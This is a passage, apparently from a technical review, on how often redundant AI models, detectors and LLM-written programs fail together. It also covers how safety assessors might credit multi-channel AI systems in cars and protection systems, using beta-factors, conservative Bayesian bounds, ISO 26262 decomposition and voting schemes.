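Machida's first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They compared three very different learning methods: a neural network, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees) and a support vector machine (which draws boundaries between the classes). The neural network was the most accurate, misclassifying 109 test images. All three methods misclassified 66 of those. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misclassified only about one image, even if the other two methods each had an error rate of 10%.

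Combining different network architectures left 29 such images, and feeding in altered copies, with added noise or shifted pixels, left 42. Experiments on Belgian road signs gave similar results. Machida summarised the results using Cov, the share of test images that at least one model gets right, and Cer, the share that all of them get right. Adding a model can never lower Cov or raise Cer. A majority vote among three models did not always beat the best single model, because the vote discards a correct answer when only one model gives it.

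*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) reports a more direct test on the same digits. The test accepted an answer only when two networks both gave it, and otherwise recorded the image as undecided. One network was wrong on 0.42% of the images and the other on 0.49%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.002%, yet they agreed on the same wrong digit for 0.21%. The second network therefore caught only half of the first network's errors, and the pair left another 0.46% of images undecided.

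Those two networks were both convolutional and differed only in numerical precision. Pairing a convolutional network with a simpler, fully connected one reduced the figure only to 0.19%. Two of the simpler networks, wrong on 1.60% and 1.51% of images, agreed on a wrong digit for 1.12%, so comparing their outputs missed nearly three-quarters of the better one's errors.

Doran and Reif also split the training images in half and trained a network on each half. The summed outputs of the two networks were correct on 99.57% of the test images, against 99.58% for one network trained on all the training images, so the diversity roughly made up for the smaller training sets. In another experiment, they rotated the 11 images of the digit 8 that a network had misclassified. Each was classified correctly at some angle, and a rotation of about 340° worked for ten of the 11. But this relied on knowing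 which images had been misclassified and what the correct answer was, information that would not be available in service.

With road signs, the severity of a misreading matters as well as its frequency. Reading a 20 km/h limit as 70 is dangerous, while confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing is usually harmless. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined three networks of different design and gave more weight to those whose typical mistakes were less dangerous. The vote adds up the probabilities the networks assign to each sign, so it gives an answer even when all three prefer different signs. It reduced severe misreadings, including on images subtly altered to mislead the networks. This supports using several networks, but the improved combined score does not show how often all three fail together.

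### Object detection in a simulated town

Machida's original measures count a whole image as a failure if a model gets one object wrong. This is too coarse for a driving system, which has to find many objects in each image. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, therefore count failures per object.

For each image x, let O(x) be the set of all real objects together with all false detections by any of the models. A model errs on an item in this set if it misses a real object or reports one that is not there. Let I(x) be the fraction of O(x) on which every model errs, and U(x) the fraction on which at least one errs. Then, averaging over the images,

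Cov_OD = 1 − average of I(x), and Cer_OD = 1 − average of U(x).

Suppose two models process an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, neither finds the dog, and neither makes a false detection. Cov_OD is then 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3. No rule for combining the outputs can recover the dog, so the lowest error rate any voting scheme could reach is the shared error, 1 − Cov_OD.

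The images came from a simulated car with five forward-facing cameras driving through a town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each camera took 2,000 images. A detection counted as correct if it named the right class and the overlap between its box and the true box was at least half of their combined area. In one series, Nagao and Machida gave the central camera's image to one to five different detectors. In the other, they gave images from one to five cameras to a single detector, YOLOv8n.

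| Number of versions | Shared error, different detectors | Shared error, different cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

Changing the detector helped more than moving the camera, perhaps because neighbouring cameras were only 30 cm apart. The gains from adding detectors also shrank quickly. The second detector halved the shared error, and the fifth removed 0.6 percentage points.

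Nagao and Machida then tested all 21 pairs from a pool of seven detectors. The shared error ranged from 7.1% for FCOS and SSD, which are unrelated designs, to 15.8% for SSD and YOLOv5n. Three detectors from the YOLO family had a shared error of 13.1%, higher than that of the FCOS and SSD pair. In this test, a developer choosing channels would have gained more from an unrelated design than from an additional detector of the same family.

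The two metrics also allow a check on independence that the study does not make. The error rates of the two models in a pair add up to the shared error rate plus the rate at which at least one errs. For FCOS and SSD, this sum is 7.1% + 32.2% = 39.3%. Independent errors would coincide at a rate equal to the product of the two models' error rates. For a given sum, that product is largest when the two rates are equal, so it is at most 19.65% × 19.65%, or 3.9%. The measured 7.1% is at least 1.8 times the rate expected under independence. All 21 pairs exceed their respective limits, and YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n exceed theirs fourfold. Even the best pair falls short of independence, though not by a very large factor at such high error rates.

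The shared error is the lowest error that voting could achieve, and actual voting schemes had much higher error. Nagao and Machida scored the combined output by mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality between 0 and 1. The best single detector scored 0.588. Keeping every detection that at least half of four detectors agreed on raised this to 0.609, but adding a fifth detector lowered it to 0.559. Combining the five cameras reduced the score under every voting rule, partly because the outer cameras' viewing angles did not match the central view used as the reference.

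The simulator supplied exact positions for every object, so annotator error could not have caused any of the overlap. Real data would add annotator error as a cause. The metrics also give a distant parked car the same weight as a child in front of the bumper, so a shared error of 4.4% could be nearly harmless or very serious, depending on which objects it involves.

### When AI writes the program

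Another group of experiments concerns ordinary software written by AI systems. The finished programs contain no trained model, and they fail because of faults in their code, as the Pascal programs in the Knight–Leveson experiment did. Slides from the System Dependability Lab (2025) at the University of Tsukuba likewise distinguish N-version programming, which guards against software faults, from N-version machine learning, which guards against prediction errors. The results below are evidence about whether AI can supply diverse software for a conventional channel, not about how often AI models running as channels fail together.

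Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with programs from 69 combinations of agent system, language model and programming language, and coincident failures again exceeded the number expected under independence. Of the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, 27 never failed in the main test. Failures among the other 21 clustered heavily. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that encloses it.

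The same mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal programs and across several vendors' agents. Among pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different agent systems did not help much either, since 87 of 158 such pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures about threefold, but much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-version average of 387. Voting gave almost no protection against the circle mistake, because it cannot help when two of the three programs share it. The worst of the 17,296 possible triples still failed on 419 inputs. At the 95th percentile, a triple also failed on 419 inputs, compared with 429 for a single program.

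Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered far more tasks, with 224 programming problems, twelve language models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 20 tests of extreme cases, such as the largest permitted input. Programs that failed three basic tests dropped out. To find out how much redundancy achieved, the team compared the improvement from voting with the improvement that independent failures would have allowed:

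effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single).

Here R_single is the average share of problems that one program solves completely, R_vote is the share that the majority solves, and R_independent is the share that the majority would solve if the programs failed independently. A single program solved 88% of the problems on average, while majority votes of three and five programs solved 90% and 91%. Effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, so voting achieved less than half the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, effectiveness dropped to 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five.

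Mixing models mattered most, mixing programming languages helped a little, and rewording the prompt made hardly any difference. The least correlated pair of models reached 0.59 with three programs. But no combination solved more problems than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98% alone. The most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97%.

The programs' failures also overlapped more on extreme cases than on ordinary ones, which is a concern for safety functions because they often act under unusual conditions. The team inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different patterns of failure often had a common origin. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 distinct patterns, most of which came from relying on a grid's overall dimensions instead of working out how its cells were connected. An assessor who looks only at the list of failed tests could therefore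 mistake one shared misconception for many separate faults.

### Shared mistakes among language models

The largest measurements of shared error are of language models, because public leaderboards publish many models' answers to the same questions. These models run side by side, so the measurements are closer to the case of several AI channels than the programming experiments are, but answering exam questions is very different from controlling equipment.

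*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard, pairs agreed on average 60% of the time. Random choice would give agreement a third of the time, because each question has three wrong options. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

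How often models give the same wrong answer matters for voting, because wrong answers win only if they match. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, more often chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about five percentage points more agreement, more than twice the increase associated with sharing a company. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly known connection, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

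Better models may agree more in their errors because they have converged on similar ways of answering. Another possible explanation, which Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that the questions two strong models still get wrong differ from the ones two weak models get wrong. Some have a wrong option that would tempt only a well-informed reader, and some probably have a mistaken answer key. Both kinds of question would raise agreement among strong models even if the models had not converged in how they work.

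Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of their stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. This result can be consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding because the two studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues tested whether two programs fail on the same tests more often than chance would predict, while Kim and colleagues tested whether two models give the same wrong answer when both fail. Stronger models could overlap less in their failures but still give the same wrong answer more often when both fail. Such agreement is more worrying than overlap for two channels that shut a plant down whenever they disagree, because it determines how many double failures go unnoticed.

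Later studies report the same pattern on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a gain of 0.41 percentage points from voting among 17 models that answer questions about images. Five of the 17 belonged to one family, and related models sometimes outvoted a correct answer from the best model.

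*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts such overlaps into a number of independent voters. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of roughly a thousand items, whereas independence predicted fewer than one such item.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models by having each estimate uncertain quantities several times. A model's repeated answers scattered almost independently around its average error on each question, but these average errors correlated strongly between models, at about 0.65 after discounting extreme values. This closely resembles the Eckhardt–Lee model, in which versions fail independently on any given demand but their failures are correlated across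 demands. Averaging repeated answers removes the scatter but not the shared error. The shared error could come from similar training text, features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key, and the data are not enough to determine which. Unlike in the study by Kim and colleagues, models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

How much a developer gains by choosing unrelated models also depends on how often they fail. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and measured how often both accepted a false one. If the two models err with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, then

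P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of the false claims with one method of reading the models' judgements, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Individual error rates were so high that about half of the joint errors would be expected even if the models failed independently. A more diverse partner can also be less accurate.

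For rare errors, the second term is larger than the first. If each model errs once in a thousand demands, the first term is 0.000001 and, with a correlation of 0.26, the second is 0.00026. Nearly all the joint failures would then come from the correlation, so differences in model family that hardly matter on a benchmark could matter a great deal in a reactor. This assumes that the correlation stays the same at such low error rates, which no experiment has established.

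### Failures near one in a million

Assessors of critical functions care about joint failures at rates of perhaps one in a million demands, but most experiments on models running side by side involve errors on a few per cent of inputs or more. The best pairs of digit classifiers agreed on a wrong digit about once in 500 images, and the 0.21% that Doran and Reif measured is only 21 images out of 10,000. If two better networks had shared no errors on those 10,000 images, the failure-free formula would have supported a claim that their joint error rate was below about 0.0003 at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million images without a shared error.

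Calculating the joint failure rate from a measured correlation instead does not avoid the problem. Two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands would share an average of one failure in a million tests if they were independent, and two if their correlation were 0.001. An experiment of that size could hardly tell the two cases apart, even though the joint failure rate is twice as high in the second. Using a correlation measured on an easier benchmark is no safer. Van der Meulen's contest programs became less independent as they became more reliable, and trained models might do the same.

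With three or more channels, knowing exactly how often each pair fails together does not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose channels A and B each fail when their own fair coin lands heads. If channel C fails whenever the two coins match, all three channels fail together a quarter of the time. If C fails whenever the coins differ, all three never fail together. In both cases, each channel fails half the time and every pair fails independently. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and measures its effect on 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed rate is based on only 17 problems that every model failed, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. If joint failures occurred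 at a rate of one in a million, observing even 17 would require about 17 million tests.

Benchmark inputs also differ from the demands on a safety function. Benchmark designers favour questions that separate good models from bad ones. Nogueira and colleagues, for instance, discarded 342 problems as too easy. That is sensible for comparing models, but most demands on a well-designed safety function ought to be easy, and its rare joint failures may come from conditions that no benchmark contains. Error rates per image are also hard to convert into failure rates per demand, because one encounter with a pedestrian spans many images. A car may lose a fraction of a second if all its detectors miss a pedestrian in one frame and find the same person in the next, but it may not brake at all if they miss that pedestrian in thirty consecutive frames. A shared error of 4.4% per object and image is compatible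 with either case, so it provides little information about the probability of failure for one encounter.

Finally, the labels need to be more accurate than the models. If annotators mislabelled one test image in a thousand, two perfect classifiers would appear to fail together on every mislabelled image, while two that had learned the annotators' mistake would appear to succeed. A test for joint failures near one in a million therefore needs labels that are wrong less often than that. Otherwise, it needs both a person to re-examine every apparent failure and a way to find failures hidden by incorrect labels.

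## How much credit can an assessor give to several AI systems together?

Suppose two AI channels watch the same process, and either can trigger a shutdown alone. Each has passed about 4,600 random demands without a failure, so an assessor can claim a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 for each at 99% confidence. The measured overlaps between AI models make it unlikely that the two fail independently, but the assessor still needs a pfd for the pair. The candidates range from 0.001, which gives no credit for the second channel, to 0.000001, which assumes independence.

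| Answer | Pfd of the pair | What the assessor has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| No credit for the second channel | 0.001 | The test results for one channel |
| Test the pair as one system | 0.0001 after 46,000 failure-free demands, 0.000001 after 4.6 million | The usual conditions on testing |
| Beta-factor of 0.1 | 0.0001 | The channels share at most a tenth of their failures |
| Conservative Bayesian inference, 10% doubt | 0.0001, falling to 0.00002 after 2,000 failure-free demands on the pair | A 90% chance that the channels fail together no more often than independent ones would |
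| Full multiplication | 0.000001 | Independence |

### No credit beyond the best channel

The pair fails only if both channels fail, so it cannot fail more often than the more reliable channel, however much their failures overlap. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) proposes treating AI as a dependent failure mode unless there is reason to do otherwise, and this bound also suits that default.

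Even this cautious answer applies only when either channel is sufficient on its own. In a two-out-of-three vote, two poor channels can outvote a good one, which can make the group worse than its best member. A fault in the part that combines the outputs also defeats every channel at once. If that part has a pfd of 0.0001, no number of channels will bring the system's pfd below that. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of fallback methods, notes that voting and handover between redundant systems add failure modes that the literature on algorithms tends to neglect. A simple combiner, such as two relay contacts in a trip circuit, is much easier to trust than software that has to match two lists of detected objects.

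An operator that gets no credit for a second channel may wonder why it should pay for one, especially one that can cause false shutdowns. The assessor can reply that the channel probably improves safety, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Testing the pair as one system

The assessor can also test the combined system as a whole, without analysing its internal structure. Pai does this for a component that contains several classifiers, scoring it with the same metrics as a single model. A test counts as a failure only if the combined output is wrong. The result already reflects failures from shared causes and from faults in the combining logic, so the assessor doesn't need a theory of how the systems' failures depend on each other.

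The pair's test record also stays free of failures when only one channel fails at a time. If each channel has a true probability of failure on demand of 0.001, each will fail about 46 times in 46,000 demands, and the pair still passes if the other channel is right every time. But if the developers retrain a channel to remove those failures, the assessor has a new pair to test.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, mention a plan to generate 50,000 test cases for the control and instrumentation systems of a proposed British reactor. That would be enough to support a probability of failure on demand of 0.0001 for a redundant pair, but supporting 0.000001 would take about ninety times as many.

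### A beta-factor or a fixed floor

If each of two channels has a pfd of 0.001, a beta-factor of 0.1 gives the pair a pfd of about 0.0001. A cruder option is a fixed floor, where the assessor accepts no figure below, say, 0.0001 for any group of channels that use the same technology. Here the two rules agree. If the developers improve each channel to 0.0001, the beta-factor gives the pair 0.00001, while the floor keeps it at 0.0001. As van der Meulen's contest programs became more reliable, the gain from a second version fell further short of what independent failures would give, which is a reason to prefer the floor for very reliable channels.

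A beta of 0.1 is hard to justify for AI. Trained models have no operating records like those for pumps, and a checklist like that of Bao and colleagues only converts judgement into a number. The available experiments suggest a higher value. When Doran and Reif compared digit classifiers, the weaker one also made about half of the better one's errors. A beta of 0.5 would give the pair a pfd of 0.0005, only a twofold credit. Those classifiers also failed far more often than a safety channel is allowed to, so even 0.5 does not transfer directly.

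An assessor could try to measure beta for the actual pair. Showing with 95% confidence that beta is below 0.1 requires a random sample of 29 failures of one channel, with the other channel correct on all 29, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If the first channel's pfd is 0.001, collecting 29 failures takes about 29,000 demands. Showing directly that the pair's pfd is below 0.0001 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 demands, so measuring beta requires almost as much testing. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, make the general point that assessing dependence directly seems as hard as measuring the whole system's pfd. Testers could find failures faster by searching for difficult inputs, but those failures would not be a random sample of the ones that occur in service.

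### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference, used earlier to combine an assessor's prior confidence in one system with its test record, can also be applied to a pair of systems. Littlewood and Povyakalo developed this version after talking to engineers who were licensing a two-channel protection system with a required pfd of 0.000001. The engineers claimed 0.0001 for one channel and 0.01 for the other, believed both figures to be very pessimistic, and multiplied them. They reasoned that this pessimism would make up for any dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this assumes the pessimism offsets the dependence without measuring either.

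Their replacement asks the assessor for a single opinion, the doubt d that the channels fail together more often than independent channels would. If the doubt turns out to be justified, the calculation assumes the worst, namely that the pair is no better than its best channel. This gives

pfd of the pair ≤ (1 − d) × p_A × p_B + d × p_A,

where p_A is the pfd of the better channel. With both channels at 0.001 and a doubt of 10%, the bound is about 0.0001. A beta-factor of 0.1 gives nearly the same number, but the two tenths mean different things. Beta is a share of the channels' failures, whereas d is the chance that the assessor has misjudged the pair, and a test record can reduce it.

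Suppose the pair now handles 2,000 demands without failure. A pair with a pfd of 0.001 would have only about a 14% chance of doing so, while an independent pair would almost certainly succeed. The record is therefore evidence against heavy dependence, and Bayes' theorem gives the new weights. The least favourable possibility is now a joint pfd of about 0.0005, since such a pair is more likely to get through 2,000 demands without failure than one with a pfd of 0.001. The bound falls to 0.00002 and the doubt to under 4%. Without the prior opinion, 2,000 failure-free demands support a pfd of only about 0.0023 at 99% confidence, although this comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian figure, which is an expected value and not a 99% limit.

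No amount of testing will take these two channels to 0.000001 by this method. That is already the figure for the favourable case, and any remaining doubt keeps the bound above it. A claim of 0.000001 needs better channels:

| Pfd of the channels | Initial doubt | Failure-free demands on the pair to support 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 and 0.001 | 10% | 43,667 |
| 0.0001 and 0.001 | 1% | 1,055 |
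| 0.00001 and 0.01 | 10% | 10,642 |
| 0.00001 and 0.01 | 5% | None |

These are very large reductions from 4.6 million, and they come mostly from the assessor's opinion. The last two rows also depend on one channel that is nearly good enough alone, but much of the reason for combining channels is to build a reliable system from less reliable ones.

Littlewood and Povyakalo found that safety engineers and regulators were willing to say things like "I am 90% confident that failures of these channels will be independent", which leaves a doubt of 10%. The natural basis for such an opinion is a review of the decisions that made the channels differ. For two networks trained on the same task, however, the side-by-side experiments consistently found that failures overlapped more than independence predicts. An assessor who takes these results seriously might put the doubt at 90%. The same formulas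 then give 0.0009 before testing and about 0.00055 after 2,000 failure-free demands, which is less than a twofold credit. An assessor might have less doubt about channels with different kinds of sensor, but the experiments did not cover them.

Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest that the method is most useful for challenging a claim. An assessor can rearrange the formula to find the largest doubt that is compatible with the claim. Suppose an operator has two channels, each with a failure probability of 0.0001, has tested the pair 10,000 times without failure, and wants to claim a failure probability of 0.000001 for the pair. The doubt can then be at most 2.6%, so the operator has to explain how it can be more than 97% sure that the channels fail together no more often than independent channels would.

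### Full multiplication

Multiplying 0.001 by 0.001 requires failure independence, and it also treats both figures as known. In practice they are estimates, and the estimates may be wrong for the same reason. If the testers used the same images for both channels and the images were too easy, both true figures are higher than claimed. Littlewood and Povyakalo studied linked uncertainty of this kind for a pair in which one channel is so simple that it may contain no faults at all. A trained network is a poor candidate for that role, but one of their inequalities applies to any two uncertain probabilities:

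expected value of p_A × p_B ≤ (mean of p_A + its standard deviation) × (mean of p_B + its standard deviation).

If each pfd has a mean and standard deviation of 0.001, the product could be as high as 0.000004 even if the channels fail independently. If the standard deviations are four times the means, it could be 25 times the product of the means. That error is serious, but much smaller than the thousandfold error that is possible if the failures themselves coincide.

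Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplicative argument simplistic. They see no strong reason to believe that failures are independent, and no feasible way to validate independence at high levels, because doing so is a variant of testing for a very small failure probability. Some situations are hard to interpret. They give the example of a Cruise self-driving taxi in an accident that threw a pedestrian under its wheels, and they doubt that any test set would have included such a case. Difficult cases also don't seem to run out as developers collect more of them.

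They concede in a footnote that it is feasible to validate modest confidence in independence and to detect signs that it is absent. Suppose two channels each have a 0.001 probability of failure per demand. If they share half of their failures, the first joint failure will appear after about 2,000 demands on average. If they share a tenth, it will take about 10,000, and if they are independent, about a million. A few thousand demands can therefore expose strong dependence, but ruling out joint failures at even ten times the independent rate takes 460,000 failure-free demands at 99% confidence. By "modest" they seem to mean a claimed failure probability of around 0.0001 for the pair, which is also about what direct testing can support.

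### The argument from approximate independence

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has the best-developed published argument for a much larger credit. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of less than one accident caused by sensing mistakes per billion hours. As with the aircraft target of the same size, checking this directly would take more than a billion hours, or a year's recordings from 3.3 million cars. The paper instead proposes building three sensing subsystems separately, each on a different technology, and letting the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous.

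A subsystem can make two kinds of critical mistake. It can miss a danger, or it can report one that does not exist, which they call a ghost. Two mistakes r₁ and r₂ are "one side c-approximate independent" if

P(r₁ and r₂) ≤ c × P(r₁) × P(r₂).

When c is 1, the mistakes coincide no more often than independent mistakes would, and when c is 5, they may coincide up to five times as often. The definition sets no lower limit because less overlap is always better.

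The majority misses a danger only if at least two of the three subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, each of the three pairs misses together with probability at most cp², so the majority misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound holds for ghosts, so the probability of either mistake is at most 6cp². With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, this is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the target. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors conclude that validation data on the order of 10⁵ hours, with each subsystem tested separately, can replace 10⁹ hours for the whole system. The 99% confidence used for the channels above would raise the requirement to about 460,000 hours per subsystem, which is still far less than 10⁹.

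The argument also works when the subsystems' failures are moderately dependent. Because p is squared, a hundredfold increase in c requires only a tenfold reduction in p, and so ten times as much testing. Suppose nearly all of every subsystem's mistakes fall in the worst 1% of driving hours, but occur independently within those hours. Then c is about 100, and the testing needed is still far below a billion hours.

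Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for a small c on the grounds that the physics of the sensors makes them fail in different ways. Radar works in bad weather, but irrelevant metal objects can interfere with it, while a camera has the opposite strengths. In fog, a camera tends to miss objects, while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there. This argument is stronger than any available for two networks that read the same image, but it covers only mistakes that start in the sensor. A gap in the training data or a bad labelling rule can affect all three subsystems even in perfect weather.

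The weak point is the assumption that c stays small as the subsystems improve. If two subsystems share a fraction β of their failures, then c = β/p. With β = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁵, c is 10,000. For c to stay at 1, they would have to share only one failure in 100,000. If β stays at 0.1 as p falls, the bound becomes 6βp, which is proportional to p instead of p². Each subsystem would then need a failure rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Validating that takes at least 600 million hours, so most of the saving in validation time disappears.

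Testing the subsystems separately cannot reveal c. At p = 10⁻⁵, c can be at most about 1.7 to meet the target, so each pair may make the same kind of mistake together only about once in six billion hours. Confirming that would take longer than the test it was meant to replace. If a single type of scene occurs once in ten million hours and defeats two subsystems, it alone causes failures at a hundred times the target rate, and 100,000 hours of recordings have only a 1% chance of containing it. The algebra in the 2017 paper is correct, but the credit depends on a judgement about sensors that an assessor cannot check with the proposed data.

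Mobileye's later design has two perception subsystems, one with cameras only and one with lidar and radar. Mobileye multiplies their separate probabilities of missing a critical object to get the probability that both miss it, which amounts to setting c to 1, and validates each subsystem against a much lower goal than the whole system. Within each subsystem, it adds algorithms that work on different principles, such as recognising a vehicle by its appearance and locating it by triangulation between cameras. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes the result as two completely separate self-driving systems. Its *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* says that fusing the sensors into one picture makes the ride more comfortable but is bad for safety. Separate systems remove many shared causes of failure, and if one car records both systems, their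 joint misses can be counted. A published count would be much stronger evidence for multiplying the probabilities than the difference between the sensors is.

The company's stated goal has also changed. *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, a summary of a later Mobileye paper, gives two requirements: the average time between failures must be at least as good as for human drivers, and the car must take no unreasonable risks. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) also describes the time between failures as a key benchmark for the industry. The 2017 paper puts fatal accidents among human drivers at about one per million hours. Showing with 99% confidence that a system matches that rate takes about 4.6 million hours of driving without a fatal accident. A large fleet could drive that many hours, so a claim to match human drivers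 depends much less on independence than a claim to meet the original target did.

### How ISO 26262 splits a requirement

Car makers can get a different kind of credit under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The standard grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. Through ASIL decomposition, a developer may split one requirement between two redundant elements and give each a lower grade, if each element can meet the original requirement alone.

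| Original grade | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, or B and B, or D and no safety grade |
| C | B and A, or C and no safety grade |
| B | A and A, or B and no safety grade |
| A | A and no safety grade |

If A counts as 1 and D as 4, the grades on each side of a decomposition add up to the same total. For software, the grades specify how rigorously engineers must develop and check it and correspond to no failure probability, so adding them does not multiply failure probabilities the way adding exponents would. Decomposition also leaves the numerical targets for random hardware failures unchanged. Two grade B elements therefore satisfy a grade D requirement without anyone claiming a failure probability for the pair.

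The standard permits the split only if the elements are sufficiently independent. The developer has to analyse dependent failures, which include both common causes and cascades, where a failure in one element causes the other to fail. Typical sources are a shared power supply, sensor, software library or calibration. The developer must argue that no such dependence can violate the original requirement, but does not have to measure a correlation. The standard also states that merely duplicating a device or a program is generally not enough. Two networks trained on the same data would be difficult to defend as sufficiently independent, since the data is an obvious common cause.

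Some of the strict safety requirements move to the part that chooses between the elements. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) gives the example of a car that must keep driving for a limited time after a failure. The logic that switches the car from normal to fallback operation must itself meet ASIL D, and must finish switching before the failure becomes dangerous.

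Decomposition also leaves a gap for AI. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that functional safety deals with hardware failures and software bugs, and that a car with neither can still make an unsafe decision. A network that overlooks a pedestrian because its training images showed nobody in that posture is working as built. Two elements could therefore pass the analysis of dependent failures and still both overlook the same pedestrian.

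### Consensus among several models

Some advocates of redundancy want more than two channels. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) borrow a method from distributed computing that keeps a network of computers working even if some of them send false or contradictory messages. The system needs 3f + 1 modules to tolerate f faulty ones, and at least 2f + 1 must agree before it acts. To tolerate one faulty module, it needs four modules, and at least three must agree. They recommend that the modules differ in architecture, training data, hardware and supplier.

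They argue that no single model can be made fully reliable and that formal proofs do not scale to large models, so a system should be designed to survive individual failures. The method works well when a module crashes or an attacker takes it over, because a single outlier cannot force a dangerous action, however badly it behaves.

However, the guarantee holds only if at most f modules are faulty, and the theory does not give the probability of that. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that a design flaw affecting more than f modules voids the guarantee, and that modules with a common bias could consistently agree on a bad decision. Suppose four modules each have a pfd of 0.001 and the system fails when two or more of them do. If their failures are independent, the system's pfd is about 0.000006. If a tenth of each module's failures come from a cause that affects all four, the system's pfd is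 slightly above 0.0001, about the same as for the pair at the start. The additional modules do not prevent failures from the shared cause, and they require extra software that must exchange messages and reach agreement in time.

The Space Shuttle had four primary computers running identical software and a fifth running independently written software as a backup. One proposal is to do the same with AI by placing a simple rule-based system beside the neural networks for situations that all the networks might misjudge.

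### Disagreement as an alarm

Several AI channels can be useful even if no one claims they are independent. In another of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a car's five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and one classifies it as a person. The car follows the majority and drives on. It could instead treat the disagreement as a warning and slow down until the modules agree. When there is no consensus, deVadoss and Artzt propose handing over to a human or switching to a safe mode.

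If a system compares two channels and responds safely to every disagreement, the only errors it misses are those where both channels give the same wrong answer. This cannot happen more often than the better channel fails, so the comparison does not worsen the claimed pfd as long as the response is safe. The benefit depends on how much the channels' failures overlap, but the assessor can treat the comparison as an extra safeguard without claiming a better pfd than that of the better channel.

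Disagreements also provide evidence that needs no labels. Whenever two channels give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Therefore

P(disagreement) ≤ p_A + p_B.

If an operator claims a pfd of 0.001 for each channel and the channels disagree on 300 of 50,000 demands (0.6%), the claim is almost certainly false. This check doesn't require knowing the right answer to any of the demands. An operator can keep counting disagreements in service and treat a rise as a sign of drift. A low count is only weak evidence that the channels are reliable, because channels that make the same mistake don't disagree.

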